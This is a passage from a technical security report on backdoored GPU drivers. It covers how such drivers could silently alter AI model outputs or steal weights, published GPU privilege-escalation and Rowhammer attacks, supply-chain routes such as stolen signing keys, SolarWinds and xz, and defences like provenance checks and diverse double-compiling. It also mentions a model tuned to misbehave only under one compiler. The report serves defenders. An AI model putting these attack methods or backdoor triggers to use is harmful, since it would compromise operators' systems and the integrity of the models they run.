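Installing a clean driver would not remove that damage, because it is in the saved weights. The clinic's hash check would not detect it either, because the developer would have computed the published hash from the corrupted weights. The surest repair is to retrain from a copy of the weights saved before the malicious driver was installed, which could be very expensive for a large model.

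Developers often train models on text that other models have written, or on a model's own attempts at a task. A wrong answer produced during inference can therefore affect the weights of a model later trained on it.

### Would it affect every model?

Every model whose launches pass through a backdoored driver is *exposed*, because the driver could alter those launches. But a given backdoor alters only the launches that match its selection rule, and only some of those alterations change the model's answer.

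The server with ten language models shows how much these numbers can differ. All ten are exposed, but a rule that matches one library GPU kernel and the clinic's matrix dimensions alters only two. If the alteration lowers the top score by 0.15 at the final multiplication, as in the first example, it changes the chosen token only where the second-highest score was less than 0.15 behind.

How often that matters depends on the length of the output. Suppose one token in 1,000 is that close. A model that answers with a single word would change one answer in 1,000. For a reply of 500 tokens, treating the tokens as independent, the chance that at least one changes is

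$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

Most of those changes would be harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym. But long replies are much more sensitive to small alterations than short ones.

The strongest evidence for a broad effect is the single branch in *GPUBreach*. The researchers found it by testing only AlexNet, and altering it also ruined four other models with quite different designs. However, all five were image classifiers running on the same versions of PyTorch and cuBLAS. A language model that used GPU kernels written in Triton for its matrix multiplications wouldn't have run the code containing that branch.

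Chen and colleagues tuned one model to misbehave only when a particular compiler prepared it for a GPU. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time with that combination and no better than chance with the other five combinations of compiler and hardware.

Because a backdoored driver may alter only selected computations, an operator who finds one should treat every model trained or run on it as suspect, but not assume that all of them gave wrong answers. A clean test of one model is little evidence that another model using the same driver was unaffected.

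## What operating-system privilege adds and how far one driver reaches

An operator who finds a backdoored driver has to work out which data it could have reached and on how many machines. The reachable data depends mostly on the privilege the malicious code had, and the number of machines depends on how the operator distributes drivers.

### A library, a driver and firmware compared

Malicious code could run in a library inside one process, in the kernel-mode driver, or in GPU firmware. What the firmware can reach depends partly on the *IOMMU*, hardware that limits which system memory a device can access.

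| | Library in one process | Kernel-mode driver | GPU firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An altered libcuda or ROCr | An altered nvidia.ko or amdgpu | Altered code on one of the GPU's small processors |
| System memory it can read and write | That process's memory | All of it | Whatever the IOMMU allows, which may be all of it |
| GPU memory it can read and write | Whatever the driver has mapped for that process | All of it | Potentially all of it, depending on the processor |
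| What it survives | A restart of the application, if the altered file is on disk | New applications and containers; also a reboot, if the altered file is on disk | New applications and containers; usually not a fresh start of the GPU by an honest driver |
| Software that can observe it | The operating system and an administrator's security tools | Tools on the same machine, unreliably; a hypervisor or another machine, more reliably | Very little on the host |

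An altered libcuda in the clinic's model process could read everything that process handles, including the weights, the patients' messages and any passwords the application has loaded. But the operating system gives each process its own memory, so the library couldn't read a patient database running under another user account on the same server.

Malicious code on the GPU can sometimes reach just as far. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, shows that a malicious GPU kernel can take over the CPU side of programs such as PyTorch by using a feature that gives GPU kernels access to the ordinary CPU memory of the process that launched them. NVIDIA's open driver has enabled this feature by default since version 535 on recent Linux kernels. The attacker gains only that process's rights.

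The kernel-mode driver has no such boundary, and it stays in place when an operator replaces the model, the framework or the whole container. A reboot removes the backdoor only if the attacker changed the driver in memory but not the file on disk.

Firmware is harder to inspect than the driver, but it isn't more powerful in every respect, because an IOMMU can restrict it. Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, note that the driver uploads new code to the GPU's small processors every time it initialises the GPU. An uncompromised driver will therefore normally overwrite malicious firmware. But graphics cards also store some start-up firmware on their own memory chip, where an altered copy could survive even if the operating system is reinstalled.

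### How kernel privilege reaches system memory

Like the GPU, the CPU uses page tables to translate a program's addresses into physical ones. It usually divides memory into pages of 4,096 bytes. Suppose the clinic's model process reads byte 100 of its page 5, and the page table places that page at physical page 900. The CPU then reads physical address

$$900 \times 4{,}096 + 100 = 3{,}686{,}500.$$

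If the table held 901 instead of 900, the same instruction would read a different page, perhaps one from the patient database. Ordinary processes can't change that number, because only the operating-system kernel can write to the page tables.

The kernel-mode driver runs as part of the kernel, so it can map other programs' memory. It rarely needs to, because 64-bit Linux normally keeps nearly all physical memory mapped for the kernel's own use. No boundary separates a GPU driver from the kernel's code for files, networking or security. A malicious driver could therefore read a patient database on the same machine directly, even if the database never uses the GPU.

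DMA offers a second route because the kernel-mode driver also writes the GPU's page tables. According to *GPUBreach*, each entry has a field that places the page in either GPU memory or system memory. Zhu and colleagues point out that the CPU doesn't check the GPU's accesses as they happen. The driver checks the program's rights once, when it creates the mapping, and a malicious driver could skip that check.

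One altered entry can be enough to take over a machine. *GPUThor* (2026) describes an attack that used Rowhammer to gain control of such entries on an RTX A6000. On a host with no active IOMMU, the researchers took under a millisecond to point an entry at system memory and give administrator rights to their own program. A driver could change the entry without Rowhammer.

Zhu and colleagues argue that DMA is useful even to a driver that can already read all of memory through the CPU, because it attracts less attention. Many tools look for intruders in the CPU's memory and page tables, but Zhu and colleagues knew of none that looked for malware on a GPU.

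### What an IOMMU stops

Without an IOMMU, a device can use physical addresses directly. With an IOMMU in its normal mode, each device gets its own set of addresses, and the IOMMU looks up every access in a table, much as the CPU does. According to AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)*, the table contains only memory explicitly mapped for the device, and any other access causes a fault.

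This can stop a faulty network card, a malicious device or altered GPU firmware from reading the patient database. *VFIO*, the Linux kernel documentation's guide to giving programs direct access to devices, calls a device's access to system memory "the greatest risk to the overall system integrity".

An IOMMU can't protect a machine from its own kernel, because the kernel decides which memory each device can access. Intel's (2025) tuning guide for network cards describes an IOMMU as keeping devices within "the boundaries set by the OS". Linux kernel documentation's *Linux IOMMU Support* says that drivers request memory mappings before they tell a device to transfer data. A malicious GPU driver could request a mapping for the patient database, and the IOMMU would then allow the GPU to access it. The driver could also read the database with the CPU, whose accesses don't go through the IOMMU.

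On many GPU servers, the IOMMU doesn't restrict DMA. AMD recommends *passthrough* mode for its Instinct data-centre accelerators. In this mode, the IOMMU manages interrupts (signals from devices to the CPU) but doesn't remap memory accesses. NVIDIA's *PCIe Multi-GPU systems* recommends the same mode for some non-virtualised servers with several GPUs, to improve performance.

AMD says that Linux enables the IOMMU by default, but *GPUThor* says Ubuntu systems with it off by default are common. The processor may explain the difference, since Zhu and colleagues were writing about Intel's IOMMU when they listed Linux distributions that left it off. A defender should check the setting on each type of server.

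The IOMMU is still worth turning on against firmware and unprivileged GPU programs, but it doesn't fully block them. *GPUBreach* gained administrator rights with the IOMMU on by corrupting data that the driver shares with the GPU and trusts.

### The 2017 attacks on NVIDIA's driver and firmware

Zhu and colleagues attacked the kernel-mode driver and the firmware of NVIDIA GPUs. They assumed an attacker who can briefly load code into the operating-system kernel and afterwards has only an ordinary user's rights.

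Zhu and colleagues' driver attack is still the closest thing to a GPU driver backdoor on the public record. They patched NVIDIA's closed-source driver in memory while it was running. The driver kept working normally until an ordinary program made a prearranged series of requests, then let that program's GPU kernel access any page of system memory. One demonstration raised the privileges of a chosen process, and another changed a running process's code, which the CPU treats as read-only.

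For the firmware attack, Zhu and colleagues altered the *microcode* (the firmware's program code) of a small processor that manages switching between programs on a Tesla C2075, adding 4 KB of code to the original 3 KB. When the altered microcode detected a certain pattern in GPU memory, it wrote to CPU memory to raise a chosen process's privileges. It detected the pattern in all ten trials, and a simple graphics test ran at the same frame rate as before. They found no trace of the added code in CPU or GPU memory, and neither did the only GPU forensics tool they could find.

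The complete firmware attack ran on nouveau, an open-source alternative to NVIDIA's driver. Tests with NVIDIA's own microcode confirmed only that simple pieces of code could be inserted without disturbing the GPU.

The results with an IOMMU were mixed:

| IOMMU mode | Does it check the GPU's accesses? | Did the attacks work? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | No | Yes |
| Passthrough | No | Yes |
| Deferred: withdrawn permissions can last up to 10 milliseconds | Yes | No |
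| Strict: Linux withdraws permissions immediately | Yes | Yes, through a weakness in how Linux cleared old permissions |

The attacks worked in strict mode, which was supposed to be the safest, and failed in deferred mode, the Linux default for an active IOMMU. The default was a limited obstacle because someone with kernel privilege could change the mode. In a preprint of the paper, Zhu and colleagues add that existing IOMMU hardware could have stopped all their attacks and that the fault was in how Linux 3.16 managed it.

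Another experiment in the paper is closer to a backdoor that alters computations. Using low-level access to the GPU, the researchers overwrote the code of a running GPU kernel so that it subtracted matrices instead of adding them. Finding the code in GPU memory took 3.1 seconds, so the method suited only long-running kernels. If the kernel's main loop was small, the change took effect only after they made the GPU reload its instructions. The experiment shows that privileged software can change a computation already in progress, but it used a test program and had no rule for selecting which computations to alter.

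The GPUs that Zhu and colleagues name belong to NVIDIA's Fermi and Kepler generations, released in 2010 and 2012, so the exact methods probably don't work on a current AI server.

The biggest change since then concerns firmware. Starting with the Maxwell generation of 2014, NVIDIA let only signed code run without restrictions on these small processors and blocked changes to the code after loading. On the Pascal generation of 2016, most of the processors denied unsigned code access to physical memory. Zhu and colleagues expected this to complicate or prevent their firmware attack, but they didn't test it.

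Firmware signing protects much less against a malicious driver than against modified firmware, because a patched driver can load NVIDIA's genuine firmware and then send it malicious commands. The signature verifies who made the firmware, but the firmware has no general way to check whether a page-table entry or GPU kernel launch matches what the application requested.

### What else a privileged driver could do

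A driver with this much access could do a lot of harm without altering any launches. With GPU memory access equivalent to the driver's, *GPUBreach* stole secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and copied a language model's weights. Zhu and colleagues took an encryption key from a running GPU kernel with a standard NVIDIA debugger, which an administrator can attach to any user's process.

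What an attacker steals affects the chance of someone noticing. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB, so sending it out over a connection of one gigabit per second would take at least

$$\frac{16 \times 8 \text{ gigabits}}{1 \text{ gigabit per second}} = 128 \text{ seconds}.$$

A monitor elsewhere on the network has a fair chance of spotting the weights being copied off the GPU server. But a patient's message might be 4,000 bytes and an encryption key 32 bytes, and either could easily go unnoticed in ordinary traffic. If the key opens the storage where the clinic keeps its weights, the attacker may not need to copy them from the GPU server.

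The driver could also tamper with logs. The clinic's record of scores would already contain the altered ones, so the driver wouldn't have to change it. But it could remove the log entry that shows when it was installed. It couldn't alter log entries already on another machine. Entries that the server sends after the installation pass through the compromised kernel first, so they are less reliable.

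A clean report from a security tool on the affected machine is weak evidence because the tool relies on the compromised kernel. As with fast16, a tool that hashes the driver's file would read it through that kernel, which could supply the original contents. A tool that lists loaded drivers also gets its list from the kernel.

A warning from such a tool is much stronger evidence, since a malicious driver has no reason to cause one. Giving consistent false answers is also difficult, because different tools read memory and files in different ways. Zhu and colleagues thought that a kernel integrity checker, which compares the kernel's code in memory with a known good version, might still have detected their patched driver.

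### Containers and virtual machines

A container has its own files but shares the host's operating-system kernel, including the kernel-mode GPU driver. An altered nvidia.ko or amdgpu can therefore affect every container on the machine that uses a GPU, however carefully someone has checked the container images.

With NVIDIA, the user-mode driver normally comes from the host too. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a small program that adds GPU support to a container after the system creates it but before it starts. NVIDIA's *Specialized Configurations with Docker* explains that a setting controls which of the driver's libraries and programs appear inside the container. Apptainer, a container system popular on supercomputers, also takes the libraries from the host so that they match the kernel-mode driver, according to its guide, *GPU and other Device Support*.

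If the clinic hashes its container image, the hash doesn't cover the copy of libcuda that the model will use, because that copy isn't in the image.

AMD divides the software differently between host and container. AMD's *Install ROCm Docker containers* (2024) says that the user-mode parts of ROCm come from the container image, and AMD's *Run ROCm Docker containers* (2026) still lists only the kernel-mode driver as required on the host. An altered ROCr in one image would affect every container made from that image, on any server, but not containers made from other images on the same servers.

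NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility* describes a package that lets an application use a newer libcuda with an older kernel-mode driver (nvidia.ko). KAUST's *cuda13 forward compatibility*, a guide for users of the Saudi university's computing cluster, shows how to install it without administrator rights, so users can choose a different libcuda for their own jobs. Doing so might avoid a backdoor in the host's libcuda, but not one in nvidia.ko. An attacker could also use the same method to supply a malicious libcuda to a single application.

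Some containers have enough privilege to change the host. AMD's instructions for running a GPU management tool in a container include an option that lets the container load code into the shared kernel. AMD warns that this reduces isolation and advises using it only with trusted containers. Malicious code in such a container could install a new driver for everyone on the machine.

A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel. If the host passes a whole GPU through to it, the virtual machine also runs its own driver for that GPU, and the host's GPU driver no longer controls it. The IOMMU then limits the GPU's memory access to that virtual machine's memory.

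| | NVIDIA container | ROCm container | Virtual machine with its own GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the kernel-mode driver | Host | Host | The virtual machine's image |
| Source of the user-mode driver | Host, normally | Container image | The virtual machine's image, or a container inside it |
| Affected by an altered GPU driver on the host? | Yes, by either part | Yes, by the kernel-mode part | Not directly |

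A backdoored driver in one customer's virtual machine could read everything in that machine, but it couldn't simply map another customer's memory. The IOMMU prevents this because the host's kernel sets its boundaries, while the malicious driver runs in the guest's kernel.

The protection mostly works in one direction. An attacker who controls the host's kernel can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on it. Confidential virtual machines are meant to prevent this, and Wang and Oswald note that protected environments for GPUs are generally designed on the assumption that an attacker can compromise the host's driver. A GPU also passes from one customer to the next, so altered firmware on the card could outlast the virtual machine that installed it, which makes signed firmware particularly valuable.

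### One driver image on 1,000 servers

NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* explains that one driver package contains both libcuda and the kernel-mode components. A single compromised package could therefore put malicious code in both.

Suppose the clinic rents capacity from a provider with 1,000 servers, each with eight GPUs. The provider builds one system image that includes the driver and copies it to every server, and customers run their models in containers. An attacker replaces the driver in that image. If the provider installs it everywhere overnight, the next morning the backdoored driver controls

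$$1{,}000 \times 8 = 8{,}000 \text{ GPUs}$$

and every customer's containers are exposed.

The driver might alter far fewer launches. If the clinic's model runs on 20 of the servers and the selection rule matches only that model, the driver alters computations on at most 160 GPUs. It could still steal data on the other 7,840.

After a complete rollout, repeating a suspicious calculation on a second server is also no longer a useful check, because that server could give the same wrong answer. Fast16 had to spread over the local network to achieve this, but here the provider's own update system distributes the driver.

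Now suppose the provider installs the image in stages: on 10 servers at first, on 100 in total after a week, and on all 1,000 after three weeks. If the provider discovers the backdoor and removes it everywhere at once, the total exposure in GPU-days (one GPU running the bad driver for one day) is:

| Day of discovery | All servers at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 | 400 |
| 14 | 112,000 | 6,160 |
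| 30 | 240,000 | 83,760 |

Installing a driver update in stages helps a great deal if someone finds the backdoor while the update is still on a few servers, but much less if they find it after the last stage.

That is hard with a narrow selection rule. If the provider picks the first 10 servers at random, the chance that none of them runs the clinic's model is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{20}{1{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 82\%.$$

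In those cases the backdoor has nothing to alter during the first week, so even perfect tests of the customers' answers would find nothing wrong. With 100 servers, the chance falls to about 12%. The provider can do better by choosing the servers so that every important model runs on at least one of them from the first day. While part of the fleet still has the old driver, the provider can also compare its answers with those from the updated servers. A backdoor rule with a start date after the last stage of the rollout would defeat both measures.

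Many operators already have procedures for testing and scheduling driver updates. NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility* mentions the rigorous testing that data centres do before they install drivers, and NVIDIA's *CUDA Compatibility* notes that driver updates may follow a separate schedule from application updates. But such tests usually check for crashes, incompatible software and lost speed, so a driver with a backdoor that changes a few answers could pass all of them.

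Staging also delays security fixes. When an update fixes a flaw that attackers already exploit, as in the NHN Cloud case, a three-week rollout leaves 900 of the 1,000 servers vulnerable until the last stage. A provider may reasonably speed up such an update, which would help an attacker who can disguise a bad driver as an urgent fix.

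## How a malicious driver could arrive and what its provenance shows

An attacker could get a malicious driver onto a provider's servers by publishing a fake package, stealing the key that signs real packages, adding code before the vendor signs the driver, or breaking into a server and replacing the driver there. *Provenance* is evidence of who built a piece of software, from what source, and how it reached the machine. Each provenance check covers only part of that path, so a malicious driver can pass a check if the attacker acted before or after the part it covers.

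### False packages and mirrors

Linux servers usually get their drivers from a *repository*, a site of packages that a program such as apt can download and install. NVIDIA and AMD each run one, and many data centres install from a local copy, called a mirror. An attacker could tamper with a mirror, set up a lookalike site, or give a malicious package a name easily mistaken for a real one.

Name confusion has already affected GPU software. PyTorch's nightly test builds needed a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch hosted in its own repository. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, Python's main public repository. Python's installer, pip, checked both repositories and chose the PyPI version. Anyone who installed a nightly build for Linux between 25 and 30 December could have received the malicious package, which sent SSH keys and other files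 to its author. A false PyTorch package for ROCm could deliver a malicious ROCr in the same way, although the 2022 package was not a driver.

Package signatures address this route. With apt, the check works as follows:

1. The administrator installs the vendor's public key on the server, usually once.
2. The vendor signs an index of the repository with the matching private key. The index contains a hash of the package list, and the list contains a hash of every package.
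3. apt checks the signature on the index, then the list against the index, then the downloaded package against the list.

If a mirror alters a package, the package no longer matches its listed hash, and changing the listed hash invalidates the signature. Passing both checks therefore proves that someone with the private key listed this exact file.

It doesn't prove that the key belongs to the vendor. An administrator who followed the setup instructions on a lookalike site would have installed the attacker's key, and every later check would pass. Nor does it prove that the package is current. A hostile mirror could keep serving last year's index, with a valid signature and a driver whose flaws are public knowledge. (apt rejects an index after its expiry date, but only if the repository sets one.)

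By default, pip doesn't check publishers' signatures on Python packages. An operator can give it a list of expected hashes, and pip will refuse any file that doesn't match. Such a list would have blocked the fake `torchtriton`.

### Stolen signing keys

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and stole data including two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software, along with their private keys. Vumetric's *Nvidia’s Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022) dates the attack to 23 February. On 1 March the group demanded that NVIDIA open-source its drivers. Within days of the leak, at least two programs that NVIDIA hadn't written appeared on VirusTotal with its signature.

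Both certificates had expired, but Windows made an exception for old drivers. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) explains that Windows accepted a driver if the signer's certificate dated from before 29 July 2015 and came from a supported authority. One of the stolen certificates was valid from 2011 to 2014, so it qualified.

Accounts differ on whether the other certificate, valid from 2015 to 2018, can be used. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* treats both as usable, while Vumetric's article excludes this one because it expired after the cut-off. But the exception depends on when a certificate was issued, so the expiry date doesn't determine whether it applies.

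Newer machines had better protection. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* reports that Windows 10 from version 1607 onwards required a stricter class of certificate for drivers if Secure Boot was on, and neither stolen certificate was of that class. According to the same article, the part of Windows that checks drivers ignored revocation, the usual remedy for a stolen certificate. However, a consultant in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) expected revocation to stop the malicious drivers. To avoid relying on revocation, administrators could write their own rules to block the two certificates, as ITPro also recommended.

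ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) explains that a code-signing certificate is supposed to establish who published a program and that nobody has altered it since. If the certificate is stolen, a valid signature still shows that the program is unaltered, but no longer shows who published it. Even if only the vendor can sign with the certificate, a valid signature does not prove that the code is harmless.

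The stolen certificates were for Windows, and Linux packages use different keys. NVIDIA replaced the key for its Linux repositories in April 2022, but gave only general security reasons. Automated installations worldwide then failed until someone added the new key. Replacing a stolen key would cause the same disruption and tempt hurried administrators to install whatever key a forum post recommended.

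A *public signing log* can help a vendor notice that someone else is using its key. The log accepts new entries but never deletes old ones, and a server installs a package only if it comes with proof that its signature is in the log. The proof is short because the log arranges its entries in a tree, where each hash covers the two hashes below it. For a log with 1,048,576 entries, the server needs only

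$$\log_2 1{,}048{,}576 = 20$$

hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A thief must then either publish the forged signature, where the vendor can see it, or hand out a package that servers refuse.

A public signature log helps expose signatures the vendor didn't make only if the vendor monitors the log and servers require proof that a driver's signature was logged. That proof doesn't show that the vendor made the signature. Windows didn't require it in 2022, and researchers found the signed malware because somebody had uploaded it to VirusTotal. The Sigstore project runs a log for open-source software, but apt and its Red Hat counterpart don't check for log entries by default, so a log wouldn't yet protect an ordinary driver installation.

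### Insertion before the vendor signs

An attacker who gets code into the driver before the vendor signs it doesn't need to steal the signing key. The best-known case involves SolarWinds, which makes network management software. Intruders planted a program on its build server, the machine that compiles the product. When a build started, the program swapped in an altered source file, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it during 2020. The intruders exploited perhaps a hundred of them. FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, discovered the operation that December.

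A backdoor can also arrive through an open-source project, as one did in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, became a maintainer, and released two versions with a backdoor in February and March 2024. On many systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a particular private key run commands through the remote-login service.

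Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The instruction that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, where other developers would have been more likely to read it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins took about half a second longer than usual and reported the backdoor on 29 March. By then it had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux distributions, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

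The backdoored SolarWinds and xz releases both passed signature checks because SolarWinds signed its update with its own key and Jia Tan was a real xz maintainer. ROCm and the Linux kernel also accept outside contributions, so an attacker could gain trust over time and get malicious code into AMD's driver, or into the open part of NVIDIA's if NVIDIA accepted the change. Andres Freund found the xz backdoor largely by luck, after noticing that it slowed SSH logins by about half a second. A GPU driver that altered only a few results might not cause a noticeable delay.

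The vendor could also insert the code deliberately, or a government could compel it to. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA already had the technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they have no kill switches or spyware, and argued that including them would help hackers.

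That dispute was about tracking and shutdown in a chip, so it isn't evidence of a driver that alters computations. It does illustrate why a signature can't rule out a backdoor shipped by the vendor, since the package would come from the right repository with a valid signature. NVIDIA has strong commercial reasons not to ship one, but customers can't confirm its denial by checking where the software came from.

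### Build records and reproducible builds

A *build record* is a signed statement of how a package was built. In a well-designed system, a build service fetches a particular version of the source, compiles it in a fresh environment, and records the source version, the build instructions and the hash of the output. It signs the record with a key that the developers can't use. Before installing the package, a customer checks the record's signature, compares the package's hash with the recorded hash, and confirms that the source is the expected one.

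A pass proves that a trusted build service attested to making this file from that source. This would have hindered Jia Tan, because a release archive that the service had generated from the public repository wouldn't have contained the extra instruction. People could already have compared the archive with the repository, but XZ's archives normally contained some generated files that the repository lacked, so a difference wasn't suspicious in itself. A build record would have done little against the SolarWinds intruders, because they controlled the build server, which would have recorded the correct source version while compiling an altered file.

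*Reproducible builds* address a compromised build server. If a vendor publishes the source $S$ and the exact tools $T$, anyone can compile the program again and compare the result with the released binary $B$:

$$\text{hash}(\text{build}(S, T)) = \text{hash}(B).$$

The intruders would then have to compromise the machine of everyone who repeats the build, including people they have never heard of.

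Compilers and packaging tools often put the current time or a folder name into their output, so two honest builds made a second apart can have different hashes. To get identical files, developers have to remove every such detail or set it to a constant value. Linux kernel modules also usually carry a signature that only the key holder can reproduce, so the person comparing them must remove it first. Debian can reproduce more than 90% of its packages in its tests, so this is practical even for a very large collection of software.

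If a driver rebuilt from source matches the distributed binary, the binary corresponds to that source, provided that the build tools haven't been compromised, but the source itself could still be malicious. Anyone who rebuilt XZ Utils from the malicious release archive with the usual tools would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

### Thompson's compiler and diverse double-compiling

Compromised tools are a harder problem than they look. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor when it compiles the login program and, when it compiles its own source code, builds both of these behaviours into the new compiler.

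The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source. The existing compiler will put them back into every later version, and anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. Reproducible builds don't help if everyone starts from the same compiler, because everyone will get the same backdoor and matching hashes.

David A. Wheeler's answer, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler of different origin. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code and $T$ the second compiler, and write $X(s)$ for the program that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. Suppose that $A$, like many compilers, is the result of compiling its own source, so $A(s) = A$. The check then has two compilations:

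$$C_1 = T(s), \qquad C_2 = C_1(s).$$

$C_1$ and $A$ contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if $A$ has not been tampered with, both do what $s$ specifies, so they should give identical output for the same input. Since $C_2 = C_1(s)$ and $A = A(s)$, $C_2$ and $A$ should then match bit for bit. If $A$ contains Thompson's trick, $C_2$ won't contain it, so the files will differ.

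$T$ can contain backdoors as long as none affects $s$ in the same way, which is plausible if unrelated people wrote it. Wheeler published the method in 2005. For his 2009 dissertation, he applied it to GCC, the compiler most Linux distributions use for the kernel, with Intel's compiler as $T$. He also showed that it exposed a deliberately corrupted compiler. The check needs deterministic compilation and proves only that $A$ matches $s$, so someone still has to read $s$.

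The method can cover the compilation of the open part of NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, which GCC normally handles, but not the PTX compiler in NVIDIA's driver package, because outsiders don't have that compiler's source code. The PTX compiler would be a natural place for Thompson's trick, since it turns other people's GPU kernels into machine code on the customer's server. AMD's compiler is open source, so outsiders could in principle apply the method to it.

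### What outsiders can inspect

These methods all depend on public source code, and the two vendors differ a lot in how much they publish. According to Mesa, NVIDIA ships open kernel modules for GPUs from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards. Older cards such as the V100 still need the closed modules. The firmware and libcuda, which handles ordinary launches, remain closed on every NVIDIA GPU.

Even for the open modules, NVIDIA's installer supplies the larger portion of nvidia.ko already compiled, to save time, according to NVIDIA's build notes. The customer's machine compiles only a thinner layer that fits the module to its Linux kernel. Both portions have public source code, and an operator can compile everything from scratch. An operator who uses the standard installation is trusting that NVIDIA's compiled file matches the published source.

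AMD's kernel-mode driver is part of the Linux kernel, and Linux distributions compile and sign it themselves. ROCr, the HIP runtime and most of ROCm's libraries are also open source. Debian and Fedora build their own ROCm packages, so an operator who distrusts AMD's build servers can get ROCr from them instead. AMD's firmware is closed source, like NVIDIA's.

| Component | Public source? | Who normally compiles it | Can outsiders rebuild it bit for bit? |
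|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA open kernel modules | Yes | NVIDIA for the larger portion, the customer's machine for the rest | Possible in principle; no official procedure known |
| libcuda and the PTX compiler | No | NVIDIA | No |
| NVIDIA firmware | No | NVIDIA | No |
| amdgpu and KFD | Yes | The Linux distribution, or the customer's machine | Possible in principle; depends on the distribution |
| ROCr and the HIP runtime | Yes | AMD, a Linux distribution, or whoever packages the framework | Possible in principle; no guarantee from AMD known |
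| AMD firmware | No | AMD | No |

As of late 2026, neither NVIDIA nor AMD appears to promise that customers can rebuild its released driver packages bit for bit. An operator can avoid the vendor's build servers for the open parts by compiling them independently, but this doesn't show that the vendor's own binaries are clean. Each update also takes some work, because NVIDIA's open modules need firmware and a libcuda from the same release.

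Public source code attracts useful scrutiny. The security firm Quarkslab found two bugs in NVIDIA's open kernel modules that an ordinary local program could exploit to read and write the operating-system kernel's memory. But the bugs were in code that anyone could read, and a malicious developer could disguise a backdoor as a similar mistake. AMD's kernel-mode driver has several million lines, most of them machine-generated definitions, and nobody outside the company is likely to read it all. For the clinic, openness mostly means that someone can check a specific suspicion about ROCr or amdgpu in the source, while checking the same suspicion about libcuda would require reverse engineering.

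### Intruders who gain administrator rights

An attacker who breaks into a server can replace the genuine driver installed on it. GPU drivers have also had vulnerabilities that attackers could use to break in. The vulnerabilities below are not backdoors, but they could give an intruder the rights needed to install one.

In *GPUBreach*, the attacker gains administrator rights by exploiting the driver's trust in data from the GPU. This step worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 and didn't depend on the GPU model, though the full attack needs memory in which the attacker can flip bits. The researchers told NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice about Rowhammer. They recommend that the driver check all data from the GPU before using it. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two other GPU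 Rowhammer attacks from the same spring, both of which need the IOMMU off.

*GPUBreach* also required error correction to be off, and found two cloud providers that left it off by default on cards of this type. In August 2026, *GPUThor* removed that requirement. The error-correcting memory on these cards repairs one wrong bit in a chunk of data and reports two, but it can mistake three wrong bits for one and change a correct bit. A day of hammering one section of an RTX A6000's memory with error correction on produced 11 errors that the card reported and one that it silently miscorrected, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

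Those 11 reported errors help defenders because each one stops all work on the card until someone resets it, so an operator who watches the error counters should notice a problem within hours. The researchers also advise against sharing a GPU between customers. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports full control of the host from all four workstation cards tested, whereas The Hacker News reports bit flips on all four but a takeover only with the A6000. The exploit code was due for release on 15 November, so operators should assume that attackers have it.

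Most large AI servers use a different type of memory, HBM, and nobody had demonstrated GPU Rowhammer in HBM when *GPUBreach* appeared. But their drivers have conventional flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September 2026 listed 114 flaws. Of these, 98 were in the display driver, the package that contains the kernel-mode driver, and NVIDIA rated 63 of them high severity and 35 medium. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that a bulletin in May listed only 14. The increase may reflect more thorough searching rather than worse code.

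The breach at NHN Cloud came two months later. The first known intrusion attempt was at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, at a data centre in Gwangju. TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, relaying Chinese state television, says the attackers used the driver flaws to get into the hypervisor. But KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) notes that NHN Cloud hasn't explained how they got from a container to the hypervisor.

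The attackers may not have used a driver flaw for that step. ThreatRoundup reports that NHN Cloud also shut off access to a compromised management tool and revoked privileges it believed had leaked. Nobody has said whether the flaws were among those in the September bulletin. The attackers had reached machines where they might have been able to replace a driver, so it would be sensible to reinstall the drivers from verified packages during the clean-up.

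### Secure Boot and file hashes

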